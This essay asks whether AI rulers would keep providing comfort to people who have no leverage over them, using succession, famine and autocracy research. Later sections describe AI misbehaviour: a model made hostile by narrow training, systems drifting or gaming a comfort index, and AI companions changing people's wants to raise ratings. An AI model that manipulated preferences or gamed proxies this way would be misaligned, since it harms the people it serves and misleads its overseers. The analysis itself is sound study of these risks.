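Habit and low cost are the protections most likely to remain under an AI ruler that people have no leverage over, because neither needs an enforcer. Together they kept Irene Triplett's pension going. But her pension was too small for anyone to want the money, whereas comfort for billions of people would be a large and visible expense even if it took a tiny share of the ruler's wealth. Alaska kept to its formula out of habit for over thirty years, until the state ran short of money. Low cost did not protect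 USAID's patients from an administration that considered the spending a waste.

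## Do rulers' intentions survive time and succession?

Habit and low cost can keep a payment going for generations, but if nobody can enforce a promise, the ruler has to keep wanting to honor it. In the provision condition, v has to stay at or above c every year. Even a sincere ruler may die, lose power or come to want something else.

### How small the yearly risk has to be

Let h be the chance that rulers withdraw comfort in a given year if they have not done so before. If h never changes, comfort lasts at least T years with probability (1 − h)^T.

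| Yearly chance of withdrawal (h) | Chance that comfort lasts a century | Chance that it lasts a millennium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

Comfort has only an even chance of lasting about 700 years if the risk of losing it is one in 1,000 each year, a risk most people would ignore. The yearly risk would have to be about one in 100,000 for comfort to have a 99% chance of lasting a thousand years.

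The yearly risk, h, could fall as rulers became more settled. If h starts at 1% and halves every 50 years, comfort has about a 48% chance of never ending. If h halves every ten years, the chance is about 86%, and half of the total risk comes in the first decade. Comfort can last forever only if h falls fast enough. If h is 1 in 101 in the first year, 1 in 102 in the second and so on, h never stops falling, but comfort has only a 50% chance of lasting a century, has a 10% chance of lasting nine centuries, and almost certainly ends at some point.

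Some regimes might become fixed, so that h drops to zero. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a society with the same nonzero chance every year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. Which state it enters depends on the relative chances. If rulers have a 1% chance each year of making the provision of comfort permanent and a 0.1% chance of ending it permanently, comfort becomes permanent about ten times out of eleven. If the two chances are reversed, it becomes permanent about once in eleven.

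People might not know which kind of regime they live under. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that their ruler's goodwill is permanent and a 50% chance that it has a 1% risk of failing each year. The chance that their comfort lasts a century is then 68%, and the chance that it lasts a millennium is 50%. After 500 comfortable years, their descendants could be 99% sure that the goodwill was permanent. The first generation has to decide whether to give up its leverage without that evidence.

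The early years may also be the most dangerous. Forethought expects machines that think much faster than people to speed up both technological change and the shifts of power that lead to wars. A single year might then bring decades' worth of turmoil, so an estimate of yearly risk that seems low by historical standards could be far too optimistic.

### When one ruler follows another

The most obvious time for a ruler's intentions to be replaced by someone else's is when the ruler dies. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) compares countries' economic growth in the five years before and after the deaths of 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents since the Second World War. It uses these deaths because leaders often lose office when the economy is doing badly, so an ordinary change of leader can't show whether the leader made the difference.

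Growth changed more around these deaths than it normally did in the same countries. The study estimates that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. For autocrats the figure is 2.1 points, enough to make a country about 50% richer after 20 years than it would be under an average autocrat. The study found no detectable effect in democracies, and among autocracies the effect was strongest where the leader faced no political parties or legislature. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death. In Mozambique, Samora Machel nationalised private land, and the economy shrank by 7.7% a year until he died in 1986, then grew by 2.4% a year.

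Economic growth is not the same as care for the population, but it shows how much can depend on one person. Growth changed most after a succession in countries where the fewest people could restrain the ruler, and nobody could restrain the AI rulers of people with no leverage.

The study also partly answers whether good autocrats tend to have good successors. If each new ruler resembled the last, a death would change little, so many successors must have been quite different. The average change was almost exactly zero, so successors were on the whole neither better nor worse. A country with an unusually good ruler should therefore expect a more ordinary one next, unless something makes successors alike. Easterly and Pennings caution in *Leader Value Added* that the result shows leaders matter in general but gives little evidence of what any particular leader contributed.

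Good performance often fades even before a ruler leaves. Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, found that growth varied far more within a leader's time in office than between leaders, and that high growth under autocrats tended to fall back towards the average. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects*, examined 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They credited each autocrat with all the growth during his rule, which should make good autocrats easy to find. Of 661 autocrats, 3.3% had growth significantly above the average, when chance alone would produce 2.5%. Significantly poor growth was much more common, at 6.8%. Most of the successful autocrats had taken over economies that were already growing well, whereas growth dropped when the bad ones arrived.

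These rulers had to manage economies with limited knowledge, and AI might make that easier. The figures give more reason to doubt that successive rulers will be competent than that they will be kind.

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) covers 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. An autocrat who names no successor gives his supporters little reason to stay loyal as he ages, because nobody can promise to reward them after his death. But naming one creates a rival with a motive to remove him. Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, eases both problems because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is young enough to wait.

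| | Eldest son inherits | Election | Brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Monarchs whom domestic opponents deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Monarchs whose sons succeeded them | 56% | 25% | 22% |

Part of the difference may come from timing, since primogeniture spread in centuries when killing kings was becoming rarer anyway. But *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, which uses the natural deaths of monarchs in 28 states, also found that succession rules mattered. A succession substantially raised the risk of civil war, and such wars declined drastically when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. *The perennial problem of succession* (OUPblog, 2022), by a co-author of Kokkonen and Sundell, stresses that a king's health mattered to common people who would never meet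 him. Wang (2018) compared more than 1,000 Chinese and European monarchs and found that Chinese emperors reigned longer, partly because looser marriage customs made them more likely to have sons, which reduced palace coups.

All this concerns whether the ruler keeps the throne. A peaceful handover would count as a success in these studies even if the heir saw no point in feeding anyone. Primogeniture picks the heir by order of birth, regardless of what he wants. According to Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, states that elected their kings or passed the crown to brothers got adults who were readier for battle, and Rousseau complained that hereditary monarchy risked putting children and imbeciles in charge.

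Longer reigns do help if each succession carries a separate risk of an uncaring ruler. A millennium takes about 46 rulers at 21.6 years each and about 110 at 9.1 years each. If each new ruler has a 5% chance of not caring about the population, the chance that all of them care is about 9% with the longer reigns and 0.4% with the shorter ones. For a 99% chance that all 46 care, each new ruler's chance of being uncaring could be no more than about 1 in 4,600.

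Even if subjects had stayed comfortable through all 961 reigns, the historical record would be too short to confirm odds like that. The reigns add up to roughly 15,700 years. By a statistical rule of thumb, when something has never happened in n years, its yearly chance could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. The yearly risk of losing that comfort could therefore still be about one in 5,000, which would leave an 83% chance of comfort lasting a millennium.

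### A ruler who never dies

Medicine might one day stop rulers from ageing, and AI systems need not age. A ruler who lived indefinitely would spare people the risks of succession. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. If he is right, immortal rulers would have prevented most of that change.

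Forethought also cites researcher Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing were eliminated. The two claims are compatible because most dictators lose power before old age can kill them. Ageing would limit a ruler much more if the ruler's machines made a coup impossible, and if such a ruler did not age either, nothing would be left to end the reign.

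Whether people should welcome an immortal ruler depends on whether they could recover from a bad one. Suppose each ruler independently has an 80% chance of being good, and mortal rulers reign for 20 years. Over a thousand years, people would have 50 mortal rulers and could expect about 40 good ones, with spells of bad rule lasting 25 years on average. With one immortal ruler, they would have an 80% chance of a thousand good years and a 20% chance of a thousand bad ones. The expected number of good years is 800 in both cases, but under the immortal ruler all thousand years depend on a single draw.

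If bad rule means hunger or humiliation that ends when the ruler does, the ruler's mortality limits the harm. People in Mozambique were better off after Machel's death, without any change in his character. But if a bad ruler would let the population die out, later good rulers come too late. If each ruler has an 80% chance of being good, the chance that 50 mortal rulers are all good is about one in 70,000, so a single permanent ruler is much safer. Anyone who recommends a permanent ruler for stability is therefore assuming either that the ruler is good or that a single bad reign would be fatal.

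Rulers who worried about their children's characters might instead hand power to an AI system that had studied their wishes. Accidents and assassins would not end its rule, so any mistake in its aims would last too.

There is some evidence that being able to replace a leader makes autocracy tolerable. Easterly describes work by the economists Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu, who found that autocracies do best when the ruling group can remove its leader and stay in power. A council that could dismiss its chairman might keep this advantage without the public's help. But it would protect the public only from leaders the council also wanted to remove.

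### Whether secure power improves or corrupts

Over a long reign, h would fall if secure power purifies, as Herd claims, and rise if power corrupts, as the old saying goes. Psychologists have tested the saying in laboratories, with mixed results.

In 1972 David Kipnis had students supervise fictitious workers who were supposedly in another room. Some students could change the workers' pay or dismiss them, while others could only try to persuade them. The students with more power interfered more often, thought less of the workers' performance and wanted less to do with them socially.

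Later researchers often tried to make people feel powerful by asking them to write about a time when they had power over someone. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who did this became worse at taking another person's point of view. When they were asked to draw a letter E on their foreheads, a third of them drew it so that it read correctly from their own perspective but backward to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of people who had written about being under someone's power. But when researchers at about 20 universities reran one of the paper's experiments with more than 2,000 students, recalling power made no detectable difference.

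Experiments that give people real control over money are more convincing. In a 2015 study, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders choose payouts for themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Those who had scored as honest behaved better at first, but power corrupted them too. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found in 2012 that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their self-image, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. This suggests that much depends on the ruler's character before they gain power.

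These experiments were short, and the leaders in them went home afterwards with a few dollars. We can learn little from them about someone who has ruled for eighty years and expects to rule for eight hundred.

The historical record covers a longer period, but it can't be used to test Herd's prediction directly because no ruler in it was fully secure. Kokkonen and Sundell cite a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik, in which most authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so by unconstitutional means, and people inside the ruling elite arranged more than two-thirds of those removals. They also cite Manuel Eisner's finding that the murder rate of European rulers fell from 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth. Even at the lower rate, a ruler would have roughly a one in six chance of being murdered over a century on the throne.

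The closest thing to a test is whether autocrats get worse the longer they rule. Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor his time in office predicted how economic growth changed after his death. They also mention a study by Christopher Clague and colleagues, which found that property and contract rights tended to improve the longer an autocrat had been in power. The economist Mancur Olson explained this by self-interest, since a ruler who expects to stay can profit from a productive population and has reason not to rob it. The political scientist Stephen Haber objects that many long-lived autocrats kept seizing property. Even if long rule made past autocrats gentler, it might not do the same for AI rulers, because Olson's incentive would disappear if they didn't need people's work.

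Some of Herd's critics also doubt that rulers would become wiser. People often improve because something hurts or goes wrong, and a ruler who can have every discomfort removed may never feel the need to. A ruler might also ask the AI for some other change of character first, and afterwards no longer want to be wiser. Herd can reply that slight goodwill is enough even without moral growth, but that reply gives up the claim that risk falls with time, and if risk doesn't fall, the table's arithmetic applies.

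### Drift without a successor

Even if the same ruler stays in power and never decides to stop providing comfort, the ruler's goodwill might change over time. Suppose comfort costs 20, the ruler values it at 25, and this value moves up or down at random by about 1 each year. The chance that the value will have dropped below the cost is nearly 60% within a century and about 86% within a millennium. If abundance cuts the cost to 1, the chance falls below 2% for a century but is still about 44% for a millennium. Lowering the cost therefore makes comfort likely to last much longer. Real people's feelings may be steadier than this, tending to return to a settled character, but nobody has been observed for long enough to show whether that would hold for a thousand years.

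New technology can also change what a society values. Forethought gives the examples of farming, which brought people together in large settlements and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. It expects this source of change to end once people have invented all the major technologies. Until then, a ruler may keep encountering ideas that did not exist when the promise was made.

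#### Rivals

With several rulers, the balance of intentions can shift even if no ruler changes his mind. Suppose that generous rulers own 90% of all resources and stingy ones 10%, and that the generous rulers' wealth grows by 2% a year and the stingy ones' by 3%. The generous share falls to 77% after a century, 33% after three centuries and 6% after five. If people are distributed in proportion to resources, a person's chance of living under a generous ruler falls by the same amount.

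This calculation is too pessimistic for the long run because the gap in growth rates should close as rulers get richer. Forethought also notes that AI systems might pursue power equally well whatever they want it for, which would largely remove the advantage of having harsh aims. A kind ruler could then compete as hard as anyone and be generous after winning. But people need food during the contest, and a ruler who plans to be generous later might let them suffer in the meantime.

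European history suggests that rivalry can eliminate whole systems of government. By 1801 every monarchy in Kokkonen and Sundell's data had either adopted primogeniture or, like Poland, fallen to foreign enemies. They call their evidence on this point tentative. If they are right, the states that survived were those that kept their rulers on the throne, not necessarily those that treated their subjects well.

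Rivalry also raises c, the cost of providing comfort, for each competing ruler. The land and energy that keep people comfortable are worth more to a ruler during an arms race, because defeat could mean losing everything. If the race doubles the cost of comfort from 20 to 40, a ruler who values it at 25 will stop providing it, even if that ruler cares about people as much as before. The cost may fall again when peace returns, but by then rulers may have converted farms into factories.

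#### Who counts and what is enough

Rulers can also keep a promise while what it provides falls behind living standards. In the 1960s the US government set its poverty line at about three times the cost of a minimal diet. It has since raised the line for prices but not for rising living standards. For a family of four, the line fell from about half of the median family's income in 1963 to less than a third now, and nobody had to vote for that decline. A guarantee of "enough" that rose only with prices would fall behind in the same way, and faster if growth were faster.

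The list of people entitled to comfort can also shrink. Kuwait's government removed tens of thousands of citizens within about a year, fast enough to attract notice. Suppose instead that a ruler excluded 0.5% of those still covered each year, perhaps for a crime, a missed registration or a parent's status. After a century, 39% of the original places would be gone even though nobody had ended the guarantee itself, and a calculation based on h alone would show no loss.

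An arrangement can also go bad because it does not change. Rizio and Skali describe a model by Daron Acemoglu in which the most productive businesspeople take power and protect themselves from competition. The economy does well at first. Later, other people become more productive than the protected families, but the barriers remain. A fixed promise of comfort could go out of date in the same way.

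#### AI systems that learn

If AI systems rule, or carry out a human ruler's wishes, their aims may shift as they learn. Forethought compares two possible designs. An AI system might store its goals separately from its knowledge, so that learning new facts doesn't change the goals. Or it might resemble people, who seem to store their values as a jumble of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which change with experience. In that case, it is hard to be confident that learning would never change its aims.

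Current language models look more like the jumble. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards, the model gave hostile answers to some unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. This sudden change came from deliberate training, so it doesn't measure slow drift, but it does show that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas.

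Founders could reset such systems or check them against stored originals, but a human ruler might see no reason to. If a system that managed food supplies for a century came to treat fewer deliveries as normal, its reports would use that standard too. A ruler who relied on those reports could remain well-meaning and not learn that anything had changed.

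## Can rulers know what people need if people cannot complain?

If an AI system came to treat shrinking food deliveries as normal, the people going hungry would know something was wrong. In most societies they could tell an official, a journalist or a politician. Their complaint would inform the ruler and might also give him a reason to act, because people who complain may later strike, riot or vote against him.

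This second effect is part of qL, the expected loss from retaliation, in the provision condition. The first effect does not appear in the condition, because it assumes that a ruler knows what people need and whether they have it. A ruler who valued people's comfort far above its cost might still let them suffer because nobody had told him. People without leverage can't give a ruler a reason to act, but AI might be able to keep him informed.

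### Famine, the press and elections

The economist Amartya Sen (1999) claims in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. India had famines until British rule ended, including one in Bengal in 1943 that killed 2–3 million people. According to Sen, the famines stopped once India had a free press and competing parties, though harvests still sometimes failed.

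*Freedom Favors Development* (Sen, 1996) argues that complaint helps prevent famines by giving rulers both a reason to act and the information they need. Rulers don't die in famines, so those who face no elections or critics lose little by allowing one. Newspapers also give early warning of droughts and job losses, even when the facts embarrass the government. In the early 1980s, food production fell by 17% in Botswana and 38% in Zimbabwe, and neither had a famine. It fell by only 11–12% in Sudan and Ethiopia, but both did. Sen attributes the difference to opposition parties and newspapers that would have punished the governments of Botswana and Zimbabwe for doing nothing.

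Critics have found exceptions. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, argues that the widely reported hunger in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67 was a famine by Sen's own definition. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), the political scientists Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer attribute the government's inaction to the small number of people affected and their limited political influence. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, describes a famine in a country with a free press and a government that paid close attention to food. He blames worsening relations with the foreign donors on whom Malawi's weak government depended.

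These exceptions limit Sen's claim more than they refute it. Alex de Waal, who wrote the World Peace Foundation's article, compared famines with a yearly score for freedom of expression and found that most of them, especially the largest, struck where governments censored speech. Almost all the famines in freer countries occurred where the state had collapsed or couldn't act, or where the victims belonged to a targeted minority. Another World Peace Foundation analysis lists 22 famines in Africa since independence, of which 13 happened under autocracies without meaningful elections, eight under autocracies with unfree elections, and one, in Nigeria in 2016, under an electoral democracy. But 17 of the 22 happened during conflicts, so war may explain some of the difference.

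Bihar is the most relevant case for people without leverage, because the news got out but the government had little reason to respond. Malawi's government had the news and apparently wanted to help, but lacked the means. Rulers with advanced AI would have the means, so their subjects would be more likely to end up like people in Bihar than people in Malawi.

Famine is also unusually easy to publicise. Pictures of starving people arouse sympathy at once, whereas slower harms need explaining. Sen notes that India stopped having famines but did much less about chronic undernourishment, illiteracy and inequality between men and women.

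### The grain quotas of the Great Leap Forward

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's Great Famine of 1959–61, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's drive to industrialise the country. Sen reports that as the famine approached its peak, the authorities believed they had 100 million tons more grain than they did, because local officials competing for credit had sent them rosy reports. This seems to support Herd's view that lying subordinates caused rulers' worst blunders, but a detailed study of the famine suggests that the lies were only part of the problem.

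Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that the countryside had enough food on average. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people had about 2,300 calories each per day, compared with the roughly 1,900 needed for heavy work and healthy child development. But the food was not where people needed it, and death rates were highest in the regions that grew the most grain per person.

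The cause lay partly in how the state collected grain. At the start of each year, planners set a quota for every region based on the surplus they expected it to grow. They often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so they worked from figures that were at least two years old. Officials collected the quota in the autumn regardless of the actual harvest. The state had banned private grain stores and stopped peasants from moving away, so villagers had to live on what was left.

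Meng and colleagues illustrate the effect with two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tons of grain. Region A normally grows 250 tons and region B grows 170, but both harvests fall by 20% one year in five. The planners want to give everyone the same amount on average, so every year they send the city 106 tons from A and 29 from B.

| | Normal harvest | Left after the quota | Bad harvest | Left after the quota |
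|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 250 | 144 | 200 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 141 | 136 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 134 | 0 | 134 |

In a bad year, people on the best farmland go hungry, even though the country has grown 336 tons and needs only 300. Planners who knew the size of the harvest could have given each of the three places 112 tons.

To test this explanation, Meng and colleagues estimated harvests in 19 provinces from weather, land and population, since officials had exaggerated the production figures. They also used the 1990 census to count survivors born in each year in 511 counties, because few survivors from the famine years would suggest many deaths or few births. Death rates were higher when the harvest fell further below what planners would have expected. By a rough calculation, the inflexible quotas explain 32–43% of the deaths. Other causes, such as the zeal of local leaders, would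 account for the rest.

A 2010 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, described an early version of the study as applied Mises and Hayek, after two economists who argued that central planners can't gather and use the knowledge spread among millions of people. Fast machines could solve the problem of slow information, but China's leaders also disbelieved a warning they received. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, warned them about the danger of famine in July 1959, months before the autumn collection, and some said that any shortfall must come from lax enforcement of collective farming. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the victims had died.

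Rigid quotas also had a purpose. Local leaders under-reported harvests to keep grain for themselves or their villages, and over-reported them to win promotion. Meng and colleagues point out that a fixed quota reduced the incentive for both kinds of lie, because the state would take the same amount whatever anyone reported. However, it also made planners ignore true reports.

The Communist Party had come to power promising to end famines, and many villagers trusted that promise, so they did not insist on keeping enough grain. Survivors recalled that peasants and local leaders expected the state to refill their stores when they ran out. Some local leaders handed over the quota partly because they believed this and partly because they feared punishment.

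### The same request, with and without a threat

Famines can't show how much of a complaint's effect comes from information and how much from threat, because both are usually missing at once. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, separated the two in an experiment. They wrote to 2,103 Chinese county governments through the governments' own online forums, posing as a man who had lost his job, whose wife had lost hers, and who had a sick mother and a son with school fees to pay. He asked for help getting Dibao, a cash payment for people with very low incomes.

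The researchers assigned one of four versions of the letter at random. One contained only the request. Another added that people around him had the same problem and that they would try to work out what they could "do together". A third added that he would have to report the matter to higher officials. The fourth added that he was a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party.

| What the letter added | Share of counties that replied |
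|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| A hint that people might act together | About 42% |
| A threat to tell higher officials | About 40% |
| A claim of loyalty | About 36% (may be chance) |

The hint may have worked partly by informing officials, since a shared problem is more serious than one man's. The threat to tell higher officials added no facts about the family's need, so the rise of about eight percentage points that it caused is better evidence that a complaint can work by threat alone. The threats also brought more replies that explained in detail how to get the payment.

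A third of the counties answered a polite letter with no threat in it, which is some evidence that information can be enough. But the writer was still a citizen who could have made trouble later or appealed to higher officials, even though the letter didn't mention it. The experiment also measured only replies, which take an office a few minutes, so nobody knows whether a real family would have got the money.

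Threatening to go over an official's head works only if someone higher up wants to know about bad service and can punish it. No one is above a top ruler, so he can't be reported to anyone. Reporting his AI administrators to him would achieve nothing unless he cared, and if he did, such threats might be unnecessary, because the administrators would have no career to protect and no wish to avoid work.

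### How autocrats collect complaints

Chinese officials want to hear some complaints. After a 2007 order on open government, most counties set up websites where people could submit questions and criticism. According to Chen and colleagues, staff typically send regular summaries to the county's top officials, and superiors judge offices by how quickly and fully they deal with submissions. Vietnam's National Assembly serves a similar purpose because some delegates raise problems from their own districts.

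These channels let a regime collect information while limiting the threat to its rule. Fewer than 5% of the Chinese forums published new posts immediately, and on most of them staff reviewed posts first. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that Chinese censors mainly remove discussion of protests and other joint action, and leave up criticism that helps the government learn what is going wrong.

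The officials who read the complaints still worry that unanswered ones will lead to unrest. A ruler with robot police would not have that worry. He might keep the forums, since they cost little to run, or he might stop reading them. He would also have less reason to censor, since he would have nothing to fear from a crowd, and that could help people.

### What an honest AI could find out

Herd replies that a loyal superintelligence would know far more than any petition office and would have no reason to flatter its owner. With such a system, China could have used satellites to estimate the harvest before it was gathered, weighed every delivery, and changed the quotas the same day. If Meng and colleagues are right, a flexible system could have prevented roughly a third of the deaths even if the government had been no kinder. An AI with no ambitions of its own would also have been harder to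 dismiss than Peng, whom his colleagues could treat as a political opponent.

Such a system would also detect problems among people who seldom complain. People use a petition office only if they can write, know it exists and think it worth the trouble. Infants and people with severe dementia can't use it at all. A monitor that checked everyone's weight, temperature and sleep would find a starving child whose parents had hidden the problem. It could also talk with each adult every week in their own language and recall what they had said ten years earlier.

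Some needs, however, leave few physical signs, and others leave signs that could mean several things.

| Need | What a monitor might detect | What somebody would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Weight loss, low blood sugar | Whether the person is fasting by choice |
| Treatment | Fever, a growing tumour | Whether the patient wants the treatment |
| A burial rite | Grief | Where, when and with whom it must take place |
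| Redress for an insult | Stress, poor sleep | Who did what, and what would put it right |
| Something new | Perhaps nothing | The want itself |

A patient interviewer could learn most of what is in the last column, and an AI might be a very good interviewer. The new want is the hardest to learn about, because people may not have it until they have talked with one another. Sen argues that even the idea of an economic need takes shape in public discussion. His example is the Indian state of Kerala, where couples came to see a small family as a happy one after much public debate about what constant childbearing did to young women's lives. Twenty years earlier, many of those women might have truthfully said in separate interviews that they wanted large families.

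An AI ruler, or a human ruler with AI, could therefore learn about new wants only if people were free to argue with one another and the monitor treated what they said as evidence. A secure ruler might well allow that. Herd expects basically good rulers to permit free speech, because controlling people's thoughts is so plainly wrong. But a ruler who found the discussions tiresome could end them with a single order, and would then stop learning what people had come to want.

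### A comfort index that leaves something out

A ruler who promised comfort would probably want to measure whether people had it. Suppose an AI system gives each region a comfort index, the average of its scores out of 100 for food, housing, health and entertainment. One region is a farming valley where families bury their dead beside their ancestors and eat together at the graves every autumn. The system finds that the houses are cold and the hospital is far away. It moves everyone to warm flats in a town 200 kilometres away and covers the valley with solar panels.

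| | Before the move | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 80 | 90 |
| Housing | 70 | 85 |
| Health | 75 | 85 |
| Entertainment | 75 | 90 |
| **Comfort index** | **75** | **87.5** |
| Able to bury and honour the dead by custom (not in the index) | 90 | 30 |
| Average of all five | 78 | 76 |

The index rose by 12.5 points, while an average that gave the graves equal weight would have fallen by two. This happened without anyone lying or any sensor failing. The index also caused harm because it gave the system a reason to use the land for anything that raised one of the four scores, but no reason to spare the graves.

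The monitor might notice that many people felt low each autumn. Adding mood to the index would help only if the system investigated the cause and could act on what it found. Otherwise it might offer more films or a drug. A ruler could also raise the score by changing what people wanted.

Something similar happened with a real target in China, which began pressing families to have one child in 1979. Sen describes how officials made housing and other benefits depend on obeying the limits. Births fell, but many families wanted a son, and more girls died from infanticide and neglect. Nobody had set a target for the survival of girls. Over the same period, the average number of children per couple fell from 2.8 to 2.0 in China and from 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala, which did not use compulsion.

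Founders of a comfort guarantee could let people add to the index instead of fixing it. But a fixed index, like the fixed grain quota, has the advantage that neither a mean ruler nor a greedy claimant can change it by misrepresenting what people need. Deciding who may add the graves to the index raises the same difficulties as deciding who may amend the promise itself.

### What would make a ruler act on bad news

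A ruler's chance of meeting a need is the chance of learning about it times the chance of then acting on it. Suppose that officials in an ordinary government learn of half of all serious needs and act on 80% of those, partly because they fear voters. They meet 40% of needs. If AI rulers learned of 95% of needs and still acted on 80% of those, they would meet 76%. If they acted on only 40% because people had no leverage over them, they would meet 38%, slightly less than before. In this example, better monitoring makes up for lost leverage as long as the rulers act on at least about 42% of the needs they learn of.

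AI could easily make this trade worthwhile under a kind ruler, who might order his machines to meet any reasonable need without consulting him. He would have to care only when he gave the order, and would never need to read a report. But if he didn't value people's comfort enough to pay for it, even perfect information wouldn't help them. The government knew about Bihar, and the officials who cancelled most of USAID's programmes had access to decades of data on what those programmes did.

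Rulers may also prefer not to know. The World Peace Foundation reports that authorities obstruct famine early-warning systems or manipulate their data almost everywhere the systems try to operate. Many of these governments are at war or afraid of blame. A ruler who feared nobody would have less to hide, but he might still dislike hearing that his own policy had failed. Leaders who had staked their reputations on the Great Leap Forward had strong reasons to reject Peng's warning, and a ruler can want to have been right even if he doesn't fear revolt. An honest AI answers its owner's questions truthfully, but the owner chooses the questions. By contrast, Sen points out, journalists in a country with a free press have an incentive to publish what the government would rather not hear.

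### Whether people would answer honestly

The needs that people must explain are also the hardest for a monitor to check. Someone who claims to be hungry can be weighed, but no instrument shows whether a family's rite really needs a whole hillside. People who expected their answers to affect what they received would be tempted to exaggerate, as Chinese local leaders did when it suited them.

Fear would have the opposite effect. Suppose a woman wants to complain that the official or machine in charge of her district treats people unfairly. She thinks complaining has a 10% chance of solving the problem, and solving it would be worth 20 to her, so complaining is worth 2 on average. In an ordinary society, she might lose her job for offending someone powerful, and having to find another might be a loss of 40. She will speak up as long as she thinks the chance of punishment is below 5%. If a single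 ruler supplies her food, home and medicine, and losing them would be a loss of 1,000, she will stay silent unless she thinks the chance is below 0.2%.

A subject's silence looks the same as contentment. Even a ruler who has never punished anybody and sincerely wants to know what people need will see a district without complaints and conclude that it has no problems. Sparrow expects that people would try to please kind machines, which suggests that AI rulers could be misled in the same way.

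An AI might instead try to read grievances from people's faces and private conversations. That would reveal some of what they were hiding, but it would also teach them to hide it better and give those who feared the ruler more reason for fear. Anonymous reports would be less frightening. The system could tell the ruler how many people had each complaint without naming them. Existing channels seldom offer this anonymity. About 80% of the Chinese forums asked for a name and 60% for a phone number. Even if reports were anonymous, people would have to believe that the ruler could not order his own system to identify them.

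The other way to get honest answers is to let critics speak unharmed for a long time. A rule of thumb is that after n cases without a failure, the risk of failure is probably below 3/n. People would therefore have to see about 1,500 critics come to no harm before they could be fairly sure that the risk to a critic was below one in 500. If one critic lost her home, most of that confidence would be gone, and people would have to start counting again whenever a new ruler took over.

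## Could contentment be produced instead of welfare?

People who fear a ruler may say they are content when they aren't. A ruler could also make them content by changing what they want until what they have is enough. Asking them would not expose this, because they would sincerely say they were content.

### When changing people costs less than serving them

Suppose a human ruler has promised everyone a satisfying life and put an AI system in charge of keeping that promise. Every year the system asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and it tries to maximize the total over the years. It can give people family homes, which cost 20 a year, or single rooms, which cost 3, with AI companions that talk them out of wanting a home. Each rating depends on what the person wants when they give it.

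| Option | Rating by people with their present wants | Rating by people whose wants the companions have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Family homes | 9 | 6 |
| Single rooms with companions | 2 | 10 |

If the system provides homes, nobody's wants change and people rate their lives at 9 every year. If it provides rooms, they rate their lives at 2 in the first year and at 10 in every later year. After eight years both options total 72 points, and from the ninth year the rooms are ahead. A system that maximized total ratings over a decade would choose the rooms, although everyone it moved there would have objected.

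The system would do this without considering cost. Suppose the ruler gets a value of 5 from seeing a satisfied population. He would pay 3 for rooms that produce contentment but not 20 for homes, so the provision condition holds for contentment and fails for homes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. Most methods for training AI systems treat a person's wants as a fixed reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. In the paper, the rule changes with the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first time scores −100, because Bob doesn't want to see them. Each later time scores +100, because by then he does. Showing them three times therefore scores +100 in total, more than leaving him alone.

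They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which one action permanently changes a person's wants. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average possible without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. Making the system plan over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but can create others. For example, a system that ignores the future has an incentive to show misleading headlines, because they win clicks today and lose readers' trust only later.

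The ruler could tell the system to score everything by the wants people had at the start. That would rule out the single rooms, but it would also hold people to wants they might have outgrown. In Kerala, where many couples came to prefer small families after years of public debate, such a system would have kept helping women have large ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of the same effect in whole societies, where systems that follow past preferences too closely become outdated as circumstances change.

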